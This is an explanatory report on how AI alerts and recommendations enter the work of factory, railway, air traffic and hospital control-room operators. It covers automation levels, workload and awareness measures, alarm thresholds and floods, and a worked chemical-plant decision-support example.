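# AI Recommendations in Factory, Transport and Hospital Control Rooms

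## What control-room operators do and where AI advice enters their work

A control room is a central place from which staff watch and manage something too large or spread out to oversee on foot, such as a refinery, a railway, a power grid or the beds of a large hospital. Factories widely adopted control rooms in the 1920s. In this report, operators are staff who monitor a process or network from screens and may intervene in it, such as refinery board operators, train dispatchers, air traffic controllers and hospital command centre staff.

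Much of the software on those screens is decision support, which informs or advises operators but leaves the decision to them. Engineers have long built it from hand-written rules and optimisation methods. Newer systems also use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. The output may be an alert, which signals that something needs the operator's attention, or a recommendation, which is a specific action such as "cut the feed by 10%" or "hold this train at the next station".

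### Three desks

A shift at a chemical plant starts with a handover. The outgoing operator explains which pumps are out for maintenance, which unit has been running oddly and which alarms are already active. In process plants, an alarm is an alert that requires a response. The new operator then watches schematic drawings of the plant with live values beside each vessel and pipe, trend lines for the past hours, and the alarm list. The readings come from a distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant. A large system can have many thousands of connections to instruments and valves. From the console, the operator can change a target temperature or flow, open a valve, stop a pump, send a colleague to look at the equipment, or shut the unit down.

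Operators make only small corrections most of the time. Faults differ in how quickly they can cause harm. A distillation column that drifts off specification spoils product over hours, while a reaction that produces heat faster than the cooling removes it may leave operators minutes or less to act. Plants therefore also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down automatically. A single fault can also set off an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

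A train dispatcher watches a diagram of the tracks that marks the occupied sections, and often a graph of planned and actual train positions over time. When delays or infrastructure faults disrupt the timetable, the dispatcher can hold a train, change the order in which two trains pass a junction, or send one of them by another route. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes this rescheduling and rerouting as a significant challenge that human operators have traditionally handled with some help from traffic management software. Interlocking, the equipment that stops anyone from setting two conflicting routes at once, keeps most dispatching mistakes from causing collisions. A poor decision usually causes delay instead, which spreads from train to train over the following minutes and hours.

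An air traffic controller has less time to act. The radar screen shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label for its call sign, height and speed, and the controller tells pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so a controller who first notices the conflict at 30 miles has two minutes before they meet. Others in the same system work much further ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish between strategic planning, which starts years to months before a flight, pre-tactical work in the last days and hours, and tactical control once the aircraft is flying. They point out that a planner who balances traffic up to a week ahead has ample time to review an automated recommendation. Advice that takes three minutes to check is worth less to a controller who has only two minutes to act.

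Staff in a hospital command centre manage the movement of patients. They see how many beds each ward has free, who is waiting in the emergency department for a bed, which patients may go home today, and which other hospitals want to transfer someone in. They can assign a bed, move a room up the cleaning queue, redirect a transfer or press a ward to complete a discharge. They do not treat patients, and they carry out nearly every decision by phoning or messaging someone else. Harm usually builds over hours, as a sick patient waits in a corridor or is placed on a ward without the right staff. It can happen faster in centres that also watch for patients whose condition is getting worse.

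### Supervisory control

In a chemical plant, an automatic controller (a small device or program) holds a temperature steady. It continually reads the temperature, compares it with a target value called the set point, and moves a valve to narrow the gap. The operator chooses the set point, watches whether the controller is keeping the temperature close to it, and takes over when it isn't. Engineers use the term supervisory control for this arrangement, in which automatic controllers handle routine variation and a person handles the rest. The American engineer Thomas Sheridan, who did much to establish the idea, divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened.

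The description fits a chemical plant best. On many railways, software sets the routes for trains running on time, and the dispatcher deals with the others. In air traffic, the autopilot flies the aircraft, but people still keep aircraft apart. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the whole system as human-centric, with operators ultimately responsible for safety. A hospital has no automatic controller for patient flow. Nurses, porters and cleaners handle the routine variation, and the command centre deals with the rest.

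In supervisory control, little may happen for hours before the process enters a state that the automatic controllers cannot manage. The operator then has to work out what is going on when the readings look least familiar, perhaps after losing track of the process during the quiet period. Developers of AI advice mainly target these moments. There is much room for such advice in power grid operation. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, engineers who face an overloaded line have limited access to automated decision support and mostly search for a remedy by hand, using their experience to choose adjustments to try in a simulator.

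### Stages and levels of automation

Software can take over part of this work at several points. The best-known scheme for telling them apart comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has four stages:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. A thermometer wired to a screen is a simple case.
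- Information analysis covers working memory and inference, as when a program combines several readings to estimate that a filter is clogging.
- Decision and action selection means choosing among alternatives, for instance between cutting the feed and increasing the cooling.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice, in this case moving the valve.

Each stage has its own level of automation, from none to full. For choosing an action, Parasuraman and colleagues give a scale of ten levels, starting at level 1, where the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ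 in how much the person learns afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

The levels of the other stages are less strictly defined. Software that collects information may highlight some readings or, at a higher level, hide those it classes as unimportant. Software that analyses information may project a trend forward, or it may merge dozens of measurements into one index of plant health. A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. For example, an alarm system that filters out nine in ten signals but never proposes a response is heavily automated at the first stage and not at all at the third. PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, notes that a level doesn't have to stay fixed. A designer might give operators more help during an upset than in normal running.

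The common kinds of AI output fall on the scheme as follows, with an overheating reactor as the example.

| Output | What the operator sees | Stage and level | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | "Reactor temperature high" | Acquisition, if the software only checks a limit; analysis, if a model infers a fault from several readings | Find the cause, choose a response, carry it out |
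| Forecast | "Temperature will pass the limit in 12 minutes" | Analysis; low for a simple trend, higher for a model with many inputs | Judge whether to act, choose a response, carry it out |
| Ranked list | Three ways to cool the reactor, best first | Action selection, level 3 | Choose one, or something else, and carry it out |
| Single recommendation | "Cut the feed by 10%" | Action selection, level 4 | Accept or reject it, and carry it out |

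Further down the table, the software does more of the analysis and the operator has fewer chances to notice its errors. A ranked list is less neutral than it looks, because whoever puts one option first has already made part of the choice.

A small design decision can also move a system up a level. If the recommendation to cut the feed comes with an "accept" button that changes the set point directly, the system is at level 5. In a paper on aviation, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, distinguishes two modes at this point. In "decision support" mode, the system suggests while the human decides and acts. In the next mode up, the system decides and acts, and the human merely concurs. An operator who works through the problem before pressing the button is still deciding in any ordinary sense, but one who presses it out of habit is not, and the screen looks the same in both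 cases. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on automated advice without enough checking, whether by following it or by missing what it leaves out.

The scheme describes designs better than it predicts behaviour. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. They also agree that the outcome probably depends on more than how people process information. If you know that a tool sits at level 4, you know what the operator has left to do but not how well the operator will do it.

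### Four terms and how researchers measure them

**Situation awareness** is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The researcher Mica Endsley divided it into these three parts, which she called perception, comprehension and projection. A plant operator may perceive that the level in a vessel is falling, comprehend that a pump has failed, and project that the vessel will run dry in ten minutes. Some researchers think the three-part division is too tidy. Others locate awareness in the whole team and its displays rather than in one person, which is reasonable for control rooms where several people share the same screens. Endsley's version is still the usual basis for measuring situation awareness.

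One way to measure it is to have operators rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) they do so after the task, on scales from 1 to 7. The scales cover the demand that the situation made on their attention, the attention they had available (the "supply"), and how well they understood the situation. The score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

Demand is part of the formula, so a hard shift lowers the score even if the operator understood everything.

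The other way is to ask questions that have right answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an assessor contacts the operator during the task, often by phone, and first asks whether the operator is ready for a question. Once the operator agrees, the assessor asks something like "Which of these two aircraft is lower?" while the work continues and the screens stay visible. The time the operator takes to accept roughly indicates workload. The time taken to answer correctly indicates awareness, on the reasoning that someone who follows the situation either knows the answer or knows where to look. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes SPAM as a query technique without a memory component and contrasts it with SAGAT, in which researchers remove the information from the display before asking. SPAM's weakness is that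 operators can put a question off until things calm down, so it may sample the easier moments.

**Workload** is the demand that a task makes on an operator's limited attention and time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that controllers' ability to monitor a piece of airspace is the main limit on how many aircraft it can hold. The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA calls the gold standard for subjective workload. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, treats workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance. On that view, workload depends on the operator as well as the task, so two operators can have different workloads doing the same job.

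The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance (where a high number means a poor result). Then the operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins is its weight, and the overall score is the sum of each weight times its rating, divided by 15. Suppose a dispatcher gives these answers after a bad evening:

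| Factor | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 990, and the score is 66. A plain average of the ratings would give about 52, because it gives the low physical demand of sitting in a chair the same weight as the mental demand. Many researchers use the plain average because it saves time, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

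**Trust** is the operator's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. **Reliance** is how the operator responds to the advice, by following, checking or ignoring it. Software can log these responses. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that the operator carries out. Another is response time, measured from when the advice appears to when the operator acts.

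Acceptance rate and response time are both easy to misread. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, an operator who accepts those 90 and rejects the other 10 has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 wrong ones. Only the first operator is a safeguard against bad advice. The rate is therefore informative only if someone separately determines which recommendations were right. Even then, it overstates the software's influence whenever the operator would have done the same thing without it. Response time is also ambiguous, because an operator who accepts quickly may have already diagnosed the fault or may not have looked.

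### Why ratings and behaviour can disagree

Operators who report high trust often don't follow the advice, and those who report good awareness often miss the fault. The reasons lie in both the self-reports and the measured behaviour.

Self-ratings depend on what people notice and remember. Hart and Staveland observe that operators are unlikely to be aware of every feature of a task or of the processes behind their own decisions, and that later ratings can draw only on what they remember. People also interpret "workload" differently, with some rating how hard the task was and others how hard they tried. Self-ratings are least reliable for awareness, because an operator who has missed a falling pressure does not know there is anything to report. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, finds that SART scores mostly fail to track scores from methods that test what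 the operator knows. One explanation it discusses is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload instead. People may also rate their awareness more generously after a good result.

Operators' behaviour has causes other than belief. An operator who trusts a system completely may still check every recommendation because the site's procedures require it, and one who doubts the system may follow it because only forty seconds remain and there is no better option. Workload can rise considerably before performance visibly changes, because people try harder or quietly drop less urgent tasks. Hart and Staveland note that operators who think their workload is excessive may start shedding tasks even when the objective demands are low.

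Some researchers have looked for signs of overload in the visible behaviour of control-room teams. Braarud and Pignoni (2023) explore this approach in *Behavioral Indicators* because, in their view, existing techniques for sampling workload all struggle to determine what excessive workload consists of. But if an operator ignores a recommendation, a log of behaviour alone is not enough to tell whether the operator distrusted it, was overloaded, or had good reason to think the advice was wrong.

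## Deciding when to alert the operator

Operators who ignore alerts are often right to do so, because most alerts about rare events are false even when the detector is fairly accurate. Designers decide in advance how likely an event must be before the software interrupts an operator, and the number of false alerts depends largely on that threshold.

### Alerts as thresholds

In a simple alarm, software compares one reading with a limit, such as 200°C for a reactor. A machine-learning system combines many readings into a score, often meant as the probability that a fault is under way, and alerts the operator when the score passes a threshold. Normal and faulty conditions produce overlapping scores, so each check has four possible outcomes wherever the threshold lies:

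| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of faults that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of fault-free checks that don't. Lowering the alert threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. To improve both measures at once, engineers need a better model or better data.

When an alert appears, the operator wants to know how likely it is to be true. That also depends on the base rate, the share of checks in which a fault is really present:

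share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a fault is present in 0.5% of checks, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 20,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 995 false alarms, 5% of the 19,900 fault-free checks. Only 90 of the 1,085 alerts, about 8%, are true. The absence of an alert is much more reliable, since a fault is present in only 10 of the 18,915 checks without one.

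If the software checks once a minute, 20,000 checks take two weeks, and the operator gets an alert about every 18 minutes. The specificity would have to rise above 99.5% for half of the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity. The same arithmetic applies to hospital alerts for deteriorating patients.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A detector that is usually wrong when it alerts can still be worth having. If the probability of a fault is p, staying silent costs p × (cost of a miss) on average, and alerting costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Alerting is the cheaper choice when

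p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed fault costs £50,000 and a false alarm £500, the software should alert the operator whenever the probability of a fault is above about 1%. The table below shows the same detector at different thresholds, assuming that the scores for normal and faulty conditions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | True alerts | Total cost, £50,000 per miss | Total cost, £5,000 per miss |
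|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 85% | 3 | 2,985 | 3% | £1.64m | £1.51m |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 10 | 995 | 8% | £1.00m | £0.55m |
| High | 64% | 99.5% | 36 | 100 | 39% | £1.85m | £0.23m |

If a missed fault causes the larger loss, the middle of the three thresholds gives the lowest overall loss, although 92% of its alerts are false. If a missed fault causes the smaller loss, a high threshold is better, even though it misses a third of the faults.

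The rule requires scores that are accurate as probabilities, so that faults occur in about 1% of the cases the model scores at 1%. It also uses a fixed value for the harm from a false alarm, but in a control room, each false alarm can change how the operator responds to the next alert, which may be a true one.

### How errors change the operator's behaviour

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which he used in the narrow sense of trusting that all is well when there is no alert. On his account, false alarms reduce compliance, so operators respond to alerts slowly or ignore them altogether. Missed problems reduce reliance, so operators keep checking the raw readings and have less attention for other work.

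Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects are separate. They had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help. A second had a perfect aid, a synthesised voice that sounded at every failure. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid missed no failures but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

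| Aid | Average time to respond, all failures | Average time to respond when the aid correctly alerted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students whose aid missed failures still reacted at once when it sounded. Their joystick control suffered because they watched the gauge while the aid was silent. Both results fit Meyer's account. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. But their joystick control also got worse before any alert had sounded. They watched the gauge during silences too, although they could safely have ignored it then because their aid never missed a failure.

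False alarms therefore did both kinds of damage, while misses did only one. Two earlier experiments with simulated drones had suggested the same result, but Dixon and colleagues considered their measures too weak to be conclusive. They suggest that false alarms are obvious and annoying, while misses may go unnoticed, so people who hear many false alarms conclude that the aid is simply bad. They also suggest that the extra interruptions could themselves be disruptive.

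The experiment had only eight students per group, and failures were far more common than in a real control room. But the false-alarm aid slowed people down even though 56% of its alerts were true, compared with 8% in the worked example above.

### When an aid is worse than none

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, two of the researchers behind the gauge experiment, also tried to estimate how accurate an aid must be to help. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe their method in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and repeat the analysis using a different method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it. They then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all its judgements that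 were right. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. An aid may therefore need to be right most of the time to help, or it may help even if it is wrong more often than right. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the published version of the gauge experiment, and without those studies there would be no crossing point to estimate.

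Reliability is also a poor measure when faults are rare. The detector in the worked example is right in 95% of its checks, well above any of these thresholds, but a detector that never alerted anyone would be right in 99.5%. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, FAA software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. Its reliability was above the top of their interval if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs for which it had correctly given no alert, and below the bottom if they left out correct non-alerts. The share of alerts that are true avoids this problem, but they found no dependable link between that share and people's performance in the studies they had.

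An unreliable aid does harm only if people let it affect their work, and they don't always judge sensibly how much to rely on it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold nearer 75% and warns that people may keep depending on an aid below that level when they would do better to ignore it. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking*, found the opposite problem with a fairly accurate aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People used it so poorly that pairs of human collaborators worked together much more efficiently. The 70% figure is therefore a reason to be wary of aids below it, especially for people doing several things at once, but a poor basis for approving an aid that exceeds it.

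### Alarm floods

As well as false alarms, a process plant can produce hundreds of true alarms that are useless to the operator. If a cooling pump stops, the flow falls, the temperature and pressure rise, and other equipment shuts down automatically to prevent damage. Each change crosses a limit and sets off its own alarm. On old wall panels, every alarm needed a light, wiring and space, so engineers installed them sparingly. In a modern control system, an engineer can add an alarm by typing in a limit, and many plants have accumulated thousands.

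The standard example is the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm upset several of its units on the morning of 24 July 1994, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant. A valve had stuck shut, and liquid built up behind it until it overflowed into pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. The official investigation found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

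The alarms were one of several causes. The Health and Safety Executive reports in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the control system wrongly indicated that the valve was open, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. It also cites poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator with fewer alarms would still have had a false reading for the valve, but would have had more time to notice that the liquid levels contradicted it.

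Three documents now set the usual targets for the number of alarms per operator:

| Document | Normal running | During an upset |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users | Fewer than 1 alarm per 10 minutes | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes |
| ISA-18.2, an American standard | About 1 per 10 minutes; about 2 at most | More than 10 alarms in fewer than 1% of 10-minute periods |
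| IEC 62682, an international standard based on ISA-18.2 | As ISA-18.2 | As ISA-18.2 |

In the last minutes at Milford Haven, the alarm rate was about 25 times the upset target. Averages can hide such periods. A plant with one alarm every ten minutes has 144 a day, and it would have the same total if 100 of them arrived at once. The targets are also rules of thumb about what people can handle. An operator may struggle with five unfamiliar alarms in ten minutes but cope easily with fifteen routine ones. The single detector in the worked example produces an alert every 18 minutes, which would use up more than half of the allowance for normal running.

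### Grouping, ranking and tracing alarms

Engineers can start reducing unnecessary alarms without machine learning. They can delete alarms that require no response, or add a short delay so that a reading hovering around its limit doesn't set off the same alarm repeatedly. Machine learning is more useful for finding connections between alarms, because there are too many connections to write down by hand.

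A program can group related alarms by searching past records for alarms that tend to occur together. Suppose the low-flow alarm sounded in 40 past periods, the high-temperature alarm in 50, and both in 36. At least one of them sounded in 54 periods, and both sounded in two-thirds of those. The program might then show the pair as one entry on the list. But the high temperature may have a different cause this time, and the operator may miss it by not opening the entry.

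Ranking puts the alarms with the worst consequences and the least time to respond at the top. Plants traditionally fix these priorities in advance, and a common guideline is that only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. A model can adjust the order to the current state of the plant. But it needs examples of which alarms mattered in past upsets, and a well-run plant has few serious upsets to learn from.

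Root-cause analysis identifies the fault that started the chain of alarms. A program may combine a map of the plant's pipes and equipment with statistics on which readings usually change first, then look for the fault that best explains all the alarms. The first alarm is often a poor guide, because a distant reading with a tight limit can set off an alarm before the faulty equipment does. Root-cause software also depends on accurate sensors. A program that relied on the valve position shown at Milford Haven would have ruled out the actual fault.

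Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested some of these ideas in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. One group worked with unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. A second had alarm prioritisation, which filtered out less critical alarms, and a third also had its procedures on screen. The fourth had both, plus AI support that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed steps to recover. All participants faced three faults. The hardest, a cooling failure that threatened to overheat the reactor, caused an alarm flood.

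In the flood, the group with prioritised alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group without, although the number of alarms was about the same. This is the most direct evidence here for ranking alarms, but the result comes from one of 31 statistical tests between those two groups, and chance alone would typically produce one or two results that strong. In the two simpler scenarios, prioritisation made no significant difference to errors.

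### Warning before the alarm sounds

A model can also predict an alarm. Suppose a temperature is 190°C, the limit is 200°C, and the reading is rising by 1°C a minute. A straight-line forecast gives the operator ten minutes' notice. But if an automatic controller is already increasing the cooling, the temperature may level off at 195°C, making the warning false. More elaborate models learn from past data how such episodes usually develop. Honeywell, a maker of control systems, has built alarm prediction into an assistant for plant operators. Longer forecasts are still harder to get right, because more can happen in the meantime.

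Rein and colleagues describe two tools that warn American air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading and warns two to three minutes before a conflict. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and can warn up to 20 minutes ahead, but controllers generally thought it gave too many false or needless alerts. At the time, its warnings appeared only on a secondary display, and one concern about moving them to the main radar screen was that they would distract controllers.

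Under the cost rule, an uncertain early warning can still be worth giving. Asking a colleague to look at a pump takes little effort, so a 10% chance of a fault may justify it. Shutting down the unit is expensive and requires much more certainty. Designers can therefore use a quiet early notice with a low threshold, followed by a louder alarm with a high one. They can also wait for a forecast to persist over several checks, which removes some false warnings but gives operators less time to respond.

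Good early warnings are hard to evaluate. If an operator acts on a forecast that a temperature will reach its limit, and it never does, the record looks the same as after a false alarm. Air traffic researchers have a similar problem because controllers resolve most conflicts before they occur. For the Conflict Probe tests, FAA engineers shifted the timing of recorded flights to create conflicts that no controller had resolved.

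In the formaldehyde experiment, AI support helped most when operators had few other alarms. In the two simpler scenarios, participants with AI support reacted sooner, recovered faster and had fewer alarms to deal with than those who had only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that participants with AI support acknowledged more alarms. The support combined early warning with advice on what to do, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

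### Predicting whether the operator will respond correctly

Amazu and colleagues also used their data to predict whether the operator would succeed, rather than how the plant would behave. Software that could predict an operator's failure from ordinary control-system logs could offer help in time, without eye trackers or electrodes. The models' inputs were the scenario, the type of support, the number of alarms, the number of alarms the operator acknowledged, the number of plant diagrams the operator opened, and the operator's response time.

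The best model was a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. It classified 89.5% of the test cases correctly and identified 78% of the errors. Always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time, because most participants succeeded. The number of alarms was the most informative input, followed by the scenario. The time an operator took to make the first move was not a useful input.

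A second model, a logistic regression, was right in 86% of cases. The two disagreed about which type of support worked best in the flood:

| Support | Estimated chance of success in the flood, Bayesian network | Same, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
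| The same plus AI support | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression used a single weight for the type of support across all three scenarios, so it could hardly show that a tool helps in calm conditions but not in a flood. Each estimate is also based on fewer than 25 people. Neither column is strong evidence for choosing one type of support over another.

The word "predict" may also be misleading here, because the inputs cover the whole scenario, including alarms that sounded after the operator had already made a mistake. A high alarm count may therefore be a result of failure as much as a warning of it. To show that the method works in time to help, researchers would have to test it on only the first few minutes of each scenario, without information about which fault was under way.

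Even then, a larger share of the warnings would probably be false in normal work, because trained operators are likely to fail far less often than the participants, who failed in about 28% of the test cases. If operators failed to respond correctly in 1% of cases and the Bayesian network stayed equally accurate, only about 12% of its warnings would be true.

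## Working out a recommended action: a chemical plant example

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AI support tool in the formaldehyde experiment gets from sensor readings to a recommendation. The tool uses an influence diagram, which represents the plant's physics and the cost of accidents, to find the fault and choose an action. A reinforcement-learning agent, trained by trial and error in a simulator, then refines the setting within limits that the diagram sets.

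### The tank and its forecast

The simulated plant makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. Two of the three faults in the experiment affect the methanol tank. A pump draws liquid out of the tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If too little nitrogen flows in, the pressure falls and the tank may collapse inwards, while too much may burst it. An automatic controller normally keeps the nitrogen flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour.

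The tool represents the tank as a Bayesian network, the type of model that the researchers later used to predict operators' success. Its variables include the nitrogen flow, the pressure and whether automatic mode is on. A table for each variable lists the probability of each possible value, given the values of the variables that directly affect it.

An influence diagram adds the operator's possible decisions and the costs of possible outcomes, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. A dynamic influence diagram also repeats the network over time, in this case for ten one-minute steps. The first step uses the measured pressure, and each later step starts from the pressure predicted for the step before.

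Mietkiewicz and colleagues took most of the probabilities from physical equations, so they didn't need records of past accidents. For pressure they used the gas law:

pressure = (8,314 × 298 × mass of nitrogen) ÷ (28 × volume of gas)

The pressure is in pascals, the mass in kilograms and the volume in cubic metres. The 298 is the temperature in kelvin (25°C) and the 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. The paper mislabels both numbers, but the formula is right for nitrogen.

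Suppose the gas fills 10 cubic metres and weighs 11.5 kg. The pressure is then about 101,800 pascals, inside the safe range of 101,200 to 102,600. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps removing 4 cubic metres of methanol an hour, the gas fills a slightly larger space each minute and its pressure drops. It falls to about 98,500 pascals after five minutes, and after eight it is below the model's critical limit of 96,800. A ten-minute forecast therefore shows the danger in time to act.

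The diagram uses ranges of values instead of exact ones. To fill in the pressure table, the researchers sampled 25 values from each range of mass and volume, applied the formula, and counted how often the result fell in each pressure range. Narrower ranges would make the forecast more precise, but they would also make the tables much larger. With ten ranges for each of the three variables, the pressure table has 1,000 entries, and with twenty it has 8,000.

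### Finding the fault

In the simplest scenario, the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen flow drops. Low flow alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because an operator may have chosen it. But low flow while automatic mode is on is suspicious. The tool detects such contradictions with a measure of conflict:

conflict = log [(probability of reading 1 × probability of reading 2 × …) ÷ probability of all the readings together]

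A positive result means the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic mode is on 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. In the model they coincide only 0.94% of the time, because automatic mode normally keeps the flow up. The conflict is the logarithm of 4.5 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.6.

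The tool then looks for a fault that removes the conflict. Suppose a control failure is present 1% of the time, and coincides with automatic mode and low flow 0.85% of the time. If the three were unrelated, they would coincide only 0.045% of the time, so the measure falls to about −2.9. Given the two readings, the probability of a control failure has risen from 1% to about 90%.

Different faults can produce the same readings. In another scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, and the tool at first diagnoses a control failure here too. Ten seconds later it checks again, finds that the conflict remains, and changes the diagnosis to a supply failure. It then recommends starting the backup supply, which takes two minutes, and lowering the pump power to slow the fall in pressure until then.

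### Choosing the action

Once it has a diagnosis, the tool compares the possible actions by their expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of every outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Accidents have negative values, so the best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. The table illustrates this comparison for the control failure, using invented probabilities and a cost of $1 million for either kind of accident.

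| Action | Chance that the tank collapses | Chance that it bursts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave automatic mode on | 30% | 0% | $300,000 |
| Manual control, below 4 m³ an hour | 12% | 0% | $120,000 |
| Manual control, 4 to 7 m³ an hour | 0.5% | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| Manual control, above 7 m³ an hour | 0% | 6% | $60,000 |

In this scenario, the actual tool also recommends manual control at 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. It makes a similar comparison for every decision in the diagram and shows only the actions that differ from the normal settings. This list is shorter than the plant's written procedure, which also covers troubleshooting and monitoring.

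The choice depends on the costs as well as the physics, and an outcome missing from the diagram has no effect on it. The forecast also assumes that the operator will make the best decision at every later step. An operator who takes three minutes to respond will face a lower pressure than forecast, although the tool recalculates its advice as new readings arrive.

### From a range to a single setting

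The operator can choose a nitrogen flow from 4 to 7, and the choice affects how the pressure recovers. If the pump removes 4 cubic metres of methanol an hour, a nitrogen flow of 4 does little more than stop the pressure from falling. A flow of 7 restores the pressure quickly but may raise it too far. The reinforcement-learning agent picks a value in between.

During training, the agent tries a setting in the simulator, sees what happens to the plant and receives a reward. The reward is the distance between the readings and their targets, with a minus sign in front. A pressure 300 pascals from its target earns −300, and one 100 pascals away earns −100. The agent also has to consider what each action leads to, so it learns to estimate long-term value:

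value of an action = average of (immediate reward + discount × value of the best next action)

The discount is a number, usually a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Estimates learned this way tend to be too high. The researchers therefore used TD3, an algorithm that keeps two separate estimates and uses the lower one.

The tool uses separately trained agents for nitrogen flow, pump power and the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. It consults an agent only when the diagram has detected a problem that requires adjusting that agent's setting, so each agent has to learn only a small part of the plant's behaviour.

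For the control failure, the agent proposes 5.6 cubic metres an hour. This is inside the diagram's range, so the operator sees 5.6. If the agent proposed 9, the tool would discard it and show "4 to 7" instead. Mietkiewicz and colleagues added this rule because the agent is a neural network, and people can't easily inspect how it arrives at a value. In addition, the agent's reward covers only the distance from the target, while the diagram includes the cost of accidents.

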